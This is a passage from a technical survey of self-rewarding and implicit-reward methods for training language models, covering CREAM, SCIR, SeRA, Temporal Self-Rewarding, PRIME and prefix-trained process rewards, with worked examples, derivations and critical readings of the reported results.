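Self-labelling can be described as two alternating steps. The first holds the model fixed and minimizes the DPO loss by labelling the response with the higher log-ratio as the winner. The second holds the labels fixed and trains the model on them. Neither step can raise the loss, so the process converges even when the labels are wrong.

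CREAM adds a penalty for confident preferences. Let $p$ be the model's probability that the chosen response wins. The penalty is $-\lambda\big(\log p+\log(1-p)\big)$, which is lowest at $p=0.5$. Adding it to the DPO loss and dividing by $1+2\lambda$ gives

$$-\big(C\log p+(1-C)\log(1-p)\big),\qquad C=\frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda}$$

This is ordinary DPO with weight $C$ on the assigned label and weight $1-C$ on the reversed label. Kim and colleagues used the same loss with $C$ fixed at 0.9 for their least confident pairs. CREAM applies it to every pair and estimates $C$ anew in each round:

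1. Sample five responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Rank them by the current model's log-ratio against the initial model, then rank them again by the previous model's log-ratio against the initial model.
3. For each prompt, measure the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau. This is the number of response pairs that both rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs.
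4. Convert each tau to $(\tau+1)/2$ and average over all prompts. The result is the consistency rate, which serves as $C$.
5. Take the best and worst responses in the current ranking as chosen and rejected, and train with the loss above.

Suppose the two models rank five responses as follows:

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | V | W | X | Y | Z |
| Previous | W | V | X | Z | Y |

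Five responses form ten pairs. The models disagree about V and W and about Y and Z, and agree about the other eight pairs, so $\tau=(8-2)/10=0.6$. The consistency rate, which is the share of pairs that both models order the same way, is 0.8. With $C=0.8$, the loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is $\ln4\approx1.39$. A high consistency rate doesn't guarantee that the models would choose similar training pairs. Here the current model would train on V and Z and the previous one on W and Y, so the two pairs have no response in common.

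### Results over two to five rounds

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 and Llama 2 models of about 7 billion parameters on 3,400 human-annotated examples, then ran two rounds of training on self-labelled data. The prompts for these rounds came from those examples and from the training sets of five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. The starting models had no preference training within the experiment, so the first implicit rewards reflected only what the fine-tuning had changed. Before the first round, average accuracy on the five benchmarks was 80.24% for Llama 3 and 49.35% for Llama 2.

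| Source of labels | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, hard labels | 80.99 | 80.71 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| CREAM with a hand-set rate | 80.89 | 81.29 | 48.22 | 49.95 |
| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Outside reward model and answer labels | 83.09 | 82.12 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

Llama 2 lost 9.27 points with hard labels, most of them in the second round. With CREAM, it gained only 1.16 points over the starting model, compared with 10 points with outside labels. Llama 3 gained 3.13 points with CREAM and finished above the version with outside labels. However, that version had averaged 83.09% after one round, before it lost almost five points on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Sampling error on these averages is roughly half a point, so the best rounds of the two methods are about equal.

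Wang and colleagues call their hard-label baseline a "self-rewarding language model", a name from earlier work in which the model graded its own responses when prompted, but their baseline uses implicit rewards. They tested prompted grading separately on Llama 3, where accuracy fell to 77.62% and then 77.17%. Adding the consistency rate raised these figures to 80.18% and 80.59%, about where the model had started.

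Longer runs with Llama 3 show the difference more clearly:

| Self-labelled round | Hard labels | CREAM | Reported consistency rate for CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.99 | 81.72 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 80.71 | 83.37 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 79.32 | 83.65 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 75.55 | 83.08 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 68.59 | 82.73 | 0.81 |

After five rounds with hard labels, the model's accuracy was almost 12 points below where it started. With CREAM, accuracy peaked in round 3 and then fell by about one point. Over two rounds, Llama 2 13B also fell with hard labels, from 55.41% to 49.33%, but rose to 57.46% with CREAM.

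At the first-round rate of 0.39, the loss is lowest at $p=0.39$, so training pushes the model toward the response it had marked as rejected, with about a fifth of the strength of a hard label. No positive penalty $\lambda$ can produce a $C$ below 0.5. The low value probably comes from how CREAM handles the first round, when the previous model is the initial model. That model's log-ratio against itself is zero for every response, so CREAM ranks responses by the model's plain log-probability instead. It then compares two different kinds of score, so the rate is weak evidence about whether the labels are stable.

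Wang and colleagues consider a $C$ of 0.39 acceptable, and accuracy rose in that round. But if mostly reversed labels helped, the original labels can't have been very informative. They also report 0.73 agreement between the starting model and the first-round model, which is hard to reconcile with 0.39. Anyone reusing CREAM should keep $C$ at 0.5 or above, or start measuring it in the second round.

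### Why agreement between rounds is not accuracy

CREAM ranked responses more accurately than the baselines, both on self-generated pairs with known answers and on RewardBench, but its accuracy never exceeded 70%, while its reported consistency rate reached 0.92. This gap matters because a checker is useful only if its errors differ from those of the model it checks.

Suppose two models each rank 70% of pairs correctly. The table compares the case where their errors are independent with the case where the models agree on 92% of pairs.

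| | Independent errors | Agreement on 92% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 49% | 66% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 26% |
| They disagree | 42% | 8% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 84% | 72% |

If errors were independent, agreement would raise accuracy from 70% to 84%. With 92% agreement, accuracy rises only to 72%, so a soft label of 0.92 is far too confident.

Successive models are likely to share errors because the newer model starts from the older one's weights and trains on its labels, and CREAM scores both against the same initial model. In the ideal calculation for repeated rounds, their rankings would match perfectly in both the correct run and the faulty one. Agreement also depends on how much the model changed. A round with a tiny learning rate would barely change the rankings and would produce a consistency rate near 1, whatever the quality of the labels. Like the confidence measured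 in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, consistency can increase while the model keeps making the same mistakes.

The rate was a poor indicator of quality in the longer runs. Accuracy rose between rounds 2 and 3 while the rate fell from 0.92 to 0.87, then fell in round 4 while the rate rose.

The consistency rates for the hard-label loop also need caution. Wang and colleagues report rates of 0.39 and 0.46 between successive models, which would mean that each model reverses most of its predecessor's preferences. Their average Spearman correlations, which also measure agreement between rankings, are 0.36 and 0.50. For rankings of five responses without ties, correlations that high require consistency rates of at least 0.54 and 0.60, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

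A stricter measure is how often both models pick the same best and the same worst response. In the hard-label loop, they did so on 3% and then 12% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected from two random rankings. With CREAM, they did so on 19% and then 59%. Even at 59%, successive models would have trained on different pairs for about four prompts in ten.

#### An outside model as the checker

Wang and colleagues tested whether a better checker would help by replacing the previous model with their outside reward model for one round. The current model still chose the labels, and the outside model affected only the consistency rate.

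| First round | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CREAM, checked by the previous model | 81.72 | 48.83 |
| CREAM, checked by the outside model | 81.58 | 50.16 |
| Outside model labels the pairs | 83.09 | 58.86 |

Using an outside model as the checker made no real difference for Llama 3 and gained 1.33 points for Llama 2. Using the same model to label the pairs gained ten points over the original CREAM. CREAM averages agreement over the whole dataset, so a checker can only make training more or less cautious and can't correct a particular wrong label.

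Giving each prompt its own rate should help if agreement identifies the unreliable pairs, but it lowered Llama 3's second-round accuracy from 83.37% to 82.24%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noisy estimates from ranking only five responses. Another possibility is that much of CREAM's benefit comes from softening all labels, regardless of which ones are unreliable. The hand-set rates complicate that explanation, since they did worse than the measured rate. But one of them, 0.9, was close to the measured 0.92, so the two-point gap in accuracy must come partly from the first round or from chance.

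#### Using consistency as a diagnostic

Consistency between rounds is better for detecting noisy labels than for confirming correct ones. If successive models agree on little more than half of the pairs, the labels are mostly noise and hard-label training is risky. If they agree on 90%, the labels could still be wrong, and checking them requires outside labels.

One practical check is to score a fixed set of response pairs with both the current and previous models, so that changes in their agreement rate don't come from new samples. Outside labels for several hundred of these pairs make it possible to compare accuracy on all labeled pairs with accuracy on those where the models agree. If the two accuracies are nearly equal, agreement adds no useful information. A second model trained from the same starting point with a different random seed gives a better test for noise than the previous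 model, although it would inherit the same biases.

### Comparing two kinds of internal reward

Two scores are more likely to have different errors if the model produces them in different ways. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares the implicit reward with the verdict the model gives when prompted to judge the responses.

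They first ran a loop on Mistral-7B with labels from prompted judging. In every round, the two scores disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about what chance would produce. Disagreement was nearly as high on pairs from the previous round, even though DPO had just trained the implicit reward to fit that round's verdicts. The current judge must therefore have reversed many of those verdicts.

Agreement between the implicit reward and the judge can still be useful when the two often disagree. If the implicit reward were right on 65% of pairs and the judge on 60%, with independent errors, they would agree on 53% of pairs and be right on 74% of those. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench was higher on pairs where the two scores agreed than for either score overall.

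Their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), uses agreement in two ways. At each training step, it computes both scores for every pair and applies the DPO loss only where they favour the same response. It also trains the scores to agree. Let $P$ be the preference distribution from the implicit reward and $Q$ the one from the judge, averaged over two judging prompts with the responses in both orders. When $P$ gives either response a probability above 0.7, the extra loss is

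$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+H(Q)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $P$ stays fixed. A matching loss applies to $P$ when $Q$ is confident. The entropy term prevents the scores from agreeing trivially by both staying at 50%.

The two terms add up to $-\sum Q\log P$, which is lowest when $Q$ gives all its probability to the response with the higher probability under $P$. An 80% preference in one score therefore becomes a 100% target for the other. CREAM softens uncertain labels, whereas SCIR skips pairs on which the two scores disagree and makes the remaining preferences more confident.

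Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds with 4,000 prompts each. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Change in average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 | 965 to 1,192 |
| Implicit reward | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 | 952 to 1,390 |
| Outside reward model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 | 945 to 1,291 |
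| SCIR | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 | 953 to 1,941 |

SCIR gained 14 points, more than twice the gain with the outside reward model, but its responses also doubled in length. These win rates are length-controlled and SCIR applied a length penalty in the third round, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gain. On the stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct, SCIR rose from 22.06% to 35.02%. The loop with a prompted judge peaked at 26.74% in its first round and then fell to 24.01%, although its raw win rate kept rising. Its average response grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters.

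Agreement explains only part of SCIR's lead. Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round, removing one component at a time. The win rate was 22.69% without the consistency loss and 22.43% without the selection of agreeing pairs, both well above the 18.49% at the start of that round. The other loops also lacked SCIR's length penalty, its repeated relabelling during training and its rule for choosing the reference model. Under that rule, SCIR computes the log-ratio gap against both the base model and the start-of-round model, then trains with whichever reference makes the pair harder to satisfy.

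Training the scores to agree makes them less independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy on agreeing pairs still rose over the three rounds with SCIR, while it fell in the loop without consistency training. The scores therefore hadn't simply converged on shared mistakes by that point, but three rounds are too few to rule out that they would in later rounds.

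*ConsistRM* (2026) applies consistency checks to generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of computing a score from log-probabilities. It combines the model's current preference with the average of the labels the model gave the same example in earlier training iterations, then rewards judgements that match the combined label. According to the paper, early noisy labels lose influence as later ones accumulate. But if the model has learned to reproduce its early labels, the later ones add little new information, and averaging them mostly counts the same error several times.

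### Dropping pairs with small margins

Leaving out near-ties also avoids arbitrary labels. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs by their implicit reward margin, the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If three labelled pairs have margins of 5, 0.2 and −4, this method keeps the first. It drops the second because it is nearly a tie, and the third because its label contradicts the model's own ranking.

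SeRA begins with an ordinary round of DPO on labelled pairs. In each later round, it keeps the 70% of those pairs with the largest margins. It also samples four responses to each prompt, pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and adds the self-labelled pairs with the largest margins until the dataset is back to its original size. From the third round on, it scores responses with a weighted average of the latest change in log-probability (weight 0.7) and the change before it (weight 0.3), to reduce errors specific to one round.

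Ko and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and used Claude 3 to compare them with their fine-tuned starting models. They also repeated the TinyLlama experiment after randomly flipping some of the original labels. The table shows win rates on UltraFeedback test prompts.

| Method | Pythia 2.8B | Mistral 7B | TinyLlama 1.1B | TinyLlama, 20% flipped | TinyLlama, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
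| DPO | 57.5 | 65.6 | 59.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 65.9 | 81.8 | 64.4 | 63.5 | 56.2 |
| SeRA | 71.7 | 84.4 | 73.1 | 71.1 | 68.3 |

Flipping 40% of the labels lowered iterative DPO's score by 8.2 points and SeRA's by 4.8. Random flips are the easiest kind of error for SeRA to find, because the correct labels on similar pairs train the model toward the opposite preference. Consistent errors are harder to find. If the dataset regularly rewards flattery, the model learns to assign higher implicit rewards to flattering responses, and those pairs have large positive margins.

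Selection did reduce one systematic bias. Length explained 13% of the variance in TinyLlama's implicit reward on chosen responses without selection and 8% with it. GPT-4's quality scores explained 8% in both cases. These figures pool responses to different prompts, whose implicit rewards have different zero points, so they probably understate how well the reward tracks quality within a prompt.

With SeRA, TinyLlama's win rate rose from 70.2% in round 2 to 73.1%, 74.5% and 74.8% in the next three rounds. The gains shrank, but performance didn't collapse as it did in CREAM's hard-label baseline. This stability may come as much from the original labels as from the margins, since labelled pairs made up 70% of each later dataset, a far larger share than DICE needed for Llama 3. Ko and colleagues tried different mixtures and got the best results when 30% to 70% of the pairs were self-labelled.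 Results were worse with either source alone.

On Mistral-7B, pairs chosen by implicit reward overlapped more with Claude 3's choices than pairs chosen by prompted judging did (74% against 62%), and they led to a slightly better model. Scoring with the implicit reward took 4.3 hours instead of 54.6, because a prompted judge has to write out each verdict. TinyLlama couldn't follow the judging prompt, so the implicit reward may be the only usable internal score for very small models.

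### Keeping chosen and rejected responses apart

Near-ties can become more common as a loop improves the model. The model's worst response to a prompt improves too, so the two responses in each pair become more alike. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a Llama 3.1 8B loop that used a prompted judge. Over four rounds, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size.

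The DPO gradient depends on the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. The researchers prove that this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the responses' hidden representations, so the learning signal disappears as the representations converge. Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs with similar representations can also shift probability to unintended responses. A shrinking distance between representations may therefore mean that training is going wrong as well as slowing down.

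Temporal Self-Rewarding keeps the responses apart by taking them from different stages of training. Each round has two phases:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven responses, and the current model scores all of them. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one. The rejected response is the lowest-scoring of all 14, which often comes from the initial model. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
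2. The future model writes seven more responses, and the current model scores them. If the best of these beats the chosen response from the first phase, it takes its place. DPO then starts again from the current model and trains on the updated pairs.

Each round of the temporal method includes two DPO runs, so the researchers compared two of its rounds with four rounds of ordinary self-labelling. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.73% to 19.92% with ordinary self-labelling and to 27.94% with the temporal method. Taking rejected responses from the initial model, without a future model, gave 25.73% after four rounds. Most of the gain over ordinary self-labelling therefore came from the older rejected responses.

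The difference between the methods' best rounds varied across models. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 21.53% to 34.01%, but Llama 3.1 70B improved only from 35.57% to 38.70%, and Llama 3.2 3B barely changed. Choosing the best round by its test score makes all these figures somewhat optimistic.

The temporal method doesn't make the judge more accurate. Replacing the model's own verdicts with those of an outside 13B judge considerably improved both the ordinary loop and the temporal one, while a 6B judge gave about the same results as self-judging. The method reportedly stops working if ordinary self-labelling produces no improvement, because it can only amplify an existing gain.

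If chosen responses come from recent models and rejected ones from the initial model, DPO can train the model to favour anything that changed in between, including changes unrelated to quality. The same kind of pairing could strengthen planted personality traits in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. Temporal Self-Rewarding scores the responses, which should limit this effect, but only if the judge hasn't drifted in the same way.

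In supervised versions of that experiment, traits rarely grew. When they did, the model usually also became incoherent, producing repetitive fragments or strings of emoji, and the growth generally disappeared with a different random seed. Repeated DPO from the latest weights partly avoided this incoherence. Because the responses can remain fluent, a growing trait is harder to notice. The paper suggests alternating DPO rounds with supervised training on a fixed, curated dataset, since a KL penalty on token probabilities may not stop slow changes in broader behaviour.

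## Using the reward token by token in reinforcement learning

The loops described so far give each response a single score. That score is a sum with one term per token, and reinforcement learning can use the separate terms to reward particular parts of a response. Most methods that do this get their labels from a program that checks whether the final answer is correct, rather than from the model itself.

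### Each token's log-ratio as an advantage

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of states and actions. Rafailov and colleagues apply this description to text in *From r to Q*. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Each action appends its token to the state, so the current state and action fully determine the next state.

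Let $r(s_t,a_t)$ be the reward for one token, which may be zero until the response ends. The value $V^*(s)$ is the most the policy can still expect to collect from state $s$, counting future rewards minus the KL penalty. It is zero once the response has ended. Choosing a token is then the same problem as choosing a whole response, with $r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$ in place of the reward, and the solution has the same form:

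$$\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

Write $A_t$ for beta times the token's log-ratio. Taking logarithms gives

$$A_t=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

This is the token's advantage, meaning how much the choice of this token improves on what the state was already worth. When the advantages are added up over a response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

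$$\sum_t A_t=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_0)$$

Only the value of the prompt remains. It equals the offset $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the response-level derivation and cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt.

The four-token response scored earlier had an implicit reward of 0.1 at $\beta=0.1$. Suppose it answers a question about the capital of Australia, it receives its true reward of 0.60 at the last token, and the prompt has a value of 0.50.

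| Token | Policy log-probability | Reference log-probability | Beta times log-ratio | Value before | Reward plus value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Canberra | −1.1 | −1.9 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| . | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| (end) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The advantages sum to 0.10, which is 0.60 − 0.50. The reward arrives at the end, but "Canberra" gets most of the credit because that choice determined whether the answer would be right.

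Rafailov and colleagues looked for this pattern in a Pythia 2.8B model trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management one. The token rewards changed mostly at the two errors. The test is qualitative and covers only a few examples.

The derivation also implies that searching for the response with the highest reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, is the same as searching for the most probable response under the optimal policy. The researchers tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. Using five beams raised the win rate by 10% to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, so beam search can over-optimize the implicit reward without further training.

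### What the total leaves open

The log-ratios cannot show which tokens earned the original reward. If the response above had earned 0.15 for each token instead of 0.60 at the end, its total would be the same. As long as every other response also keeps its total, the optimal policy and its log-ratios do not change. Rafailov and colleagues treat two token-level rewards as equivalent when they differ only by $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$, where $\Phi$ is a function of the state. This ambiguity does not harm training, because equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy.

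Finite data causes a more serious problem. The DPO loss depends only on the total reward for each response, so token rewards of 0.01, 0.08, 0.01 and 0 fit a pair as well as 0, 0, 0 and 0.10, which give all the credit to the token that ends the response. The correct totals for every possible response would determine the probability of every token, but a dataset contains only a tiny share of possible responses. How a trained model spreads the total over the tokens therefore depends partly on the network and its starting weights. This doesn't affect how whole responses from the dataset rank, but it can make the score of a single step meaningless.

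### Process rewards from outcome labels

An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Step scores are more informative but take a lot of resources to learn. Math-Shepherd, a common automatic method, labels a step by continuing the solution from that point several times and counting how many continuations reach the right answer. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step means generating 80 in total.

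Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid the step labels. They train a language model so that its implicit reward $\hat r(y)$ predicts whether a solution is correct. With $l=1$ for a correct solution and $l=0$ for an incorrect one, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\big(l\log\sigma(\hat r(y))+(1-l)\log(1-\sigma(\hat r(y)))\big)$$

DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions also works. To score a step, they add up the log-ratios of its tokens and multiply by beta. The justification is an identity for the sum over the first $t$ tokens:

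$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\left[\exp\big(\hat r(y)/\beta\big)\right]$$

The left side is the score of a partial solution, or prefix. The right side is a kind of average of the final scores the reference model would reach from there, with extra weight on high ones. If a prefix has two equally likely continuations with final scores of 0.1 and −0.1, its score at $\beta=0.05$ is 0.066. For any $\beta$, the prefix's score lies between the mean of the final scores, here 0, and their maximum, here 0.1.

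The identity holds for any pair of language models, including badly trained ones. It shows that a prefix score is consistent with the model's own final scores, but the final scores may be wrong.

For the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers checked the final answers. They then used the trained models to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by three different models, judging each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The table gives accuracy on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark when the trained models pick solutions and when they write their own.

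| Model | Picking solutions | Writing solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored by log-probability alone | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| Trained with KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| Trained with cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| Trained with DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |

A random solution from the three models that generate solutions is correct 39.1% of the time on average, so the DPO version gained 11.3 points. The untrained model's log-probabilities alone gave more than half of that gain. Math-Shepherd, trained on the same problems and solutions, reached 47.8%, and collecting its data and training it took 38.8 times as much computation as it did for the cross-entropy version. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the implicit model did not improve it further.

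The model that scored solutions best was also the worst at writing them. This is consistent with the finding by Razin and colleagues that a model can rank solutions well without being able to produce them. It isn't a problem here because a different model writes the solutions, but in a self-labelling loop the same model has to both write and score them.

### PRIME: updating the reward during training

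A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as reinforcement learning changes the policy. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, keep it up to date with a method called PRIME. The policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned model, and only the reference stays frozen. Each training step on mathematics or coding problems works as follows:

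1. Sample several responses to each problem from the policy, and check each one with a program.
2. Filter the problems according to how many responses were correct.
3. Score every token of the remaining responses with beta times the log-ratio between the reward model and the reference model.
4. Update the reward model on the same responses and correctness labels, using the cross-entropy loss above.
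5. For each token, add up the implicit rewards from that token to the end. Add the outcome reward, and subtract a baseline from each part. The result is the token's advantage.
6. Update the policy with the loss from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy.

PRIME raised the average score of a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model on mathematics benchmarks by 16.7 points after a brief round of supervised fine-tuning. Any reinforcement learning on correct answers would have produced much of that gain. Compared with training on the outcome reward alone, PRIME needed 2.5 times fewer samples and improved results on hard mathematics problems by 6.9%.

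The final model also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Qwen's developers built from the same base model with far more data:

| Data | PRIME model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | 230,000 | 2.5 million |
| Examples for a separate reward model | 0 | 618,000 |
| Responses sampled in reinforcement learning | 600,000 | 2.1 million |

Cui and colleagues found that updating the reward model during training was essential. The token rewards also improved several other reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO, and worked better as rewards than as estimates of a state's value.

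PRIME uses the same log-ratio as DICE, but it does not label its own responses. It uses the correctness of every sampled response both to update the reward model and to compute the policy's advantage. Without those labels, the reward model would remain identical to the reference model and every token reward would stay at zero. In DICE, the policy's log-ratio determines which response is preferred, and no outside signal can correct that choice. PRIME's success is therefore evidence that log-ratios can spread a reliable outcome label over the tokens of a response, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can supply the label itself.

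### Training on whole responses but scoring prefixes

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that these reward models are trained to fit the total reward for a complete response, but scoring a step uses only part of that total. Many ways of dividing the total among the steps fit equally well, so a model may give high scores to formatting that happens to accompany correct answers.

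Their remedy is to train every prefix. They define the score of the first $t$ tokens as an average log-ratio,

$$\bar v(t)=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}$$

and average the following loss over all $t$, with $l$ again marking a correct final answer and $m$ a positive margin:

$$-\big(l\log\sigma(\bar v(t)-m)+(1-l)\log(1-\sigma(\bar v(t)+m))\big)$$

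Every prefix of a correct solution gets the label 1, even if it contains a mistake that the solution later corrects. The label depends only on whether the policy's continuation from that point succeeded. If 30% of continuations from a prefix succeed, then without the margin the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\bar v)$ is 0.3. With the margin and training data balanced between correct and incorrect solutions, the score separates good prefixes from bad ones but no longer estimates the probability of success.

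The four-token response shows what the new loss changes. Take $\beta=1$ and $m=0$, and suppose the response is correct.

| Log-ratios of the four tokens | Whole-response loss | Prefix loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The prefix loss rules out leaving all the credit to the end. But if this response were the only one in the data, the loss would be lowest with all the credit on "It's". Other responses have to prevent that. For example, if "It's Sydney" also appears with the label 0, a high score for "It's" raises the loss on that response. Few responses share a long prefix, so scores later in a solution still depend on how the network generalizes.

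Gao and colleagues tested the models on ProcessBench, which measures how well a scorer locates errors in mathematical solutions. Its solutions are formatted differently from the training data. The table gives F1 scores (higher is better) for Yuan and colleagues' implicit process reward model, the prefix-trained version, and Q-RM, an explicit token-level reward model.

| Starting model | Whole-response training | Prefix training | Q-RM |
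|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

Prefix training helped much less with choosing among complete solutions, where average accuracy rose from 25.1% to 28.1% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 46.7% to 46.8% for Qwen3-8B. This fits the objection, since the original loss already trains the score of a complete solution. However, all the implicit models, including the prefix-trained one, located errors better when the researchers scored each step by its own log-ratios and ignored the earlier part of the prefix. This fits the objection less well, because the score that worked best was again not quite the one the loss had trained.

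#### Results in reinforcement learning

The researchers then used the prefix-trained scores in reinforcement learning, alongside the correctness labels. They also tried DistRL, a version that updates other probable tokens at each position as well as the one the policy wrote. With the log-ratio, this takes little compute because one forward pass gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

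| Starting model | Correctness labels only (GRPO) | PRIME | GRPO with prefix-trained scores | DistRL with prefix-trained scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

PRIME beat plain GRPO on the two Qwen models and did slightly worse on the two Llama models, so its advantage may not extend to every model family. The prefix-trained scores helped on all four models, but by at most half a point on the Llama models.

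Gao and colleagues tested single-token scores directly and found that they carried almost no information about whether a solution would succeed. They cut off solutions at random points, tried the five most probable next tokens at each point, and had the policy finish the solution once from each token. Across 2,500 such branches, the correlation between a token's score and eventual success was 0.02, no larger than its standard error. Finishing each branch only once adds noise, which lowers the correlation, and one token seldom determines whether a long solution succeeds. Still, the result is a reason not to read much into individual token scores. The accumulated prefix score did better, with an AUROC (the probability that a success scores above a failure) of 0.64, compared with 0.5 for chance.

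Updating the reward model during training can also make the policy worse. On Llama 3.2 1B, simple updates pushed the reward model's accuracy toward chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. This happened because the responses were imbalanced, with nearly all correct on easy problems and nearly all wrong on hard ones. One correction weights correct responses by the problem's failure rate and incorrect ones by its success rate. If seven of eight responses are correct, each correct one has weight 1/8 and the incorrect one 7/8, so the two groups have equal total weight. A second correction shifts the decision boundary according to the problem's difficulty. Together they raised the average for Qwen3-0.6B from 15.4 to 16.7.

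The choice of reference model mattered about as much. On the same model, DistRL gave 16.7 when the log-ratios were computed against the policy that had just generated the responses, and 15.2 when they were computed against the original fine-tuned model.

### Agents and random environments

An agent is a language model that acts over many turns, calling tools and replying to users. It cannot fully predict what a tool or user will send back. This breaks the cancellation behind the response-level reward. Beta times the log-ratio, written $A_t$ as before, now contains the expected value of the next state:

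$$A_t=r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]-V^*(s_t)$$

The next term in the sum subtracts the value of the state that actually occurred, which may differ from the expected one. The sum over a whole run is therefore

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_0)-\sum_t\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]\Big)$$

The last sum is the part of the reward due to luck. Suppose an agent searches for a refundable ticket, and the search has a 50% chance of finding one. A successful search leads to a reward of 1 and a failed one to a reward of 0, and the agent has no better option in either case. The two runs have the same summed log-ratios despite their different rewards. No calculation from the two models' probabilities can recover this difference, because neither model's choices caused it.

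*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li et al., 2026) points out that each log-ratio is still an exact advantage for the optimal policy. It measures how good a decision was, given what the agent knew. The paper calls this the progress advantage and computes it from already released models, with the final model as the policy and an earlier checkpoint, usually the base model, as the reference. This requires no new training or labels.

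The exact result assumes that the released model is optimal for a KL-penalized objective with that reference, which outsiders usually cannot check. Many developers clip the policy's updates instead of using a KL penalty. Oh et al. argue that clipping has a similar effect, but their proof assumes that every probability stays within a small factor of the reference model's. PPO-style clipping only limits the change from a recent version of the policy, so the total change over a long run can be much larger.

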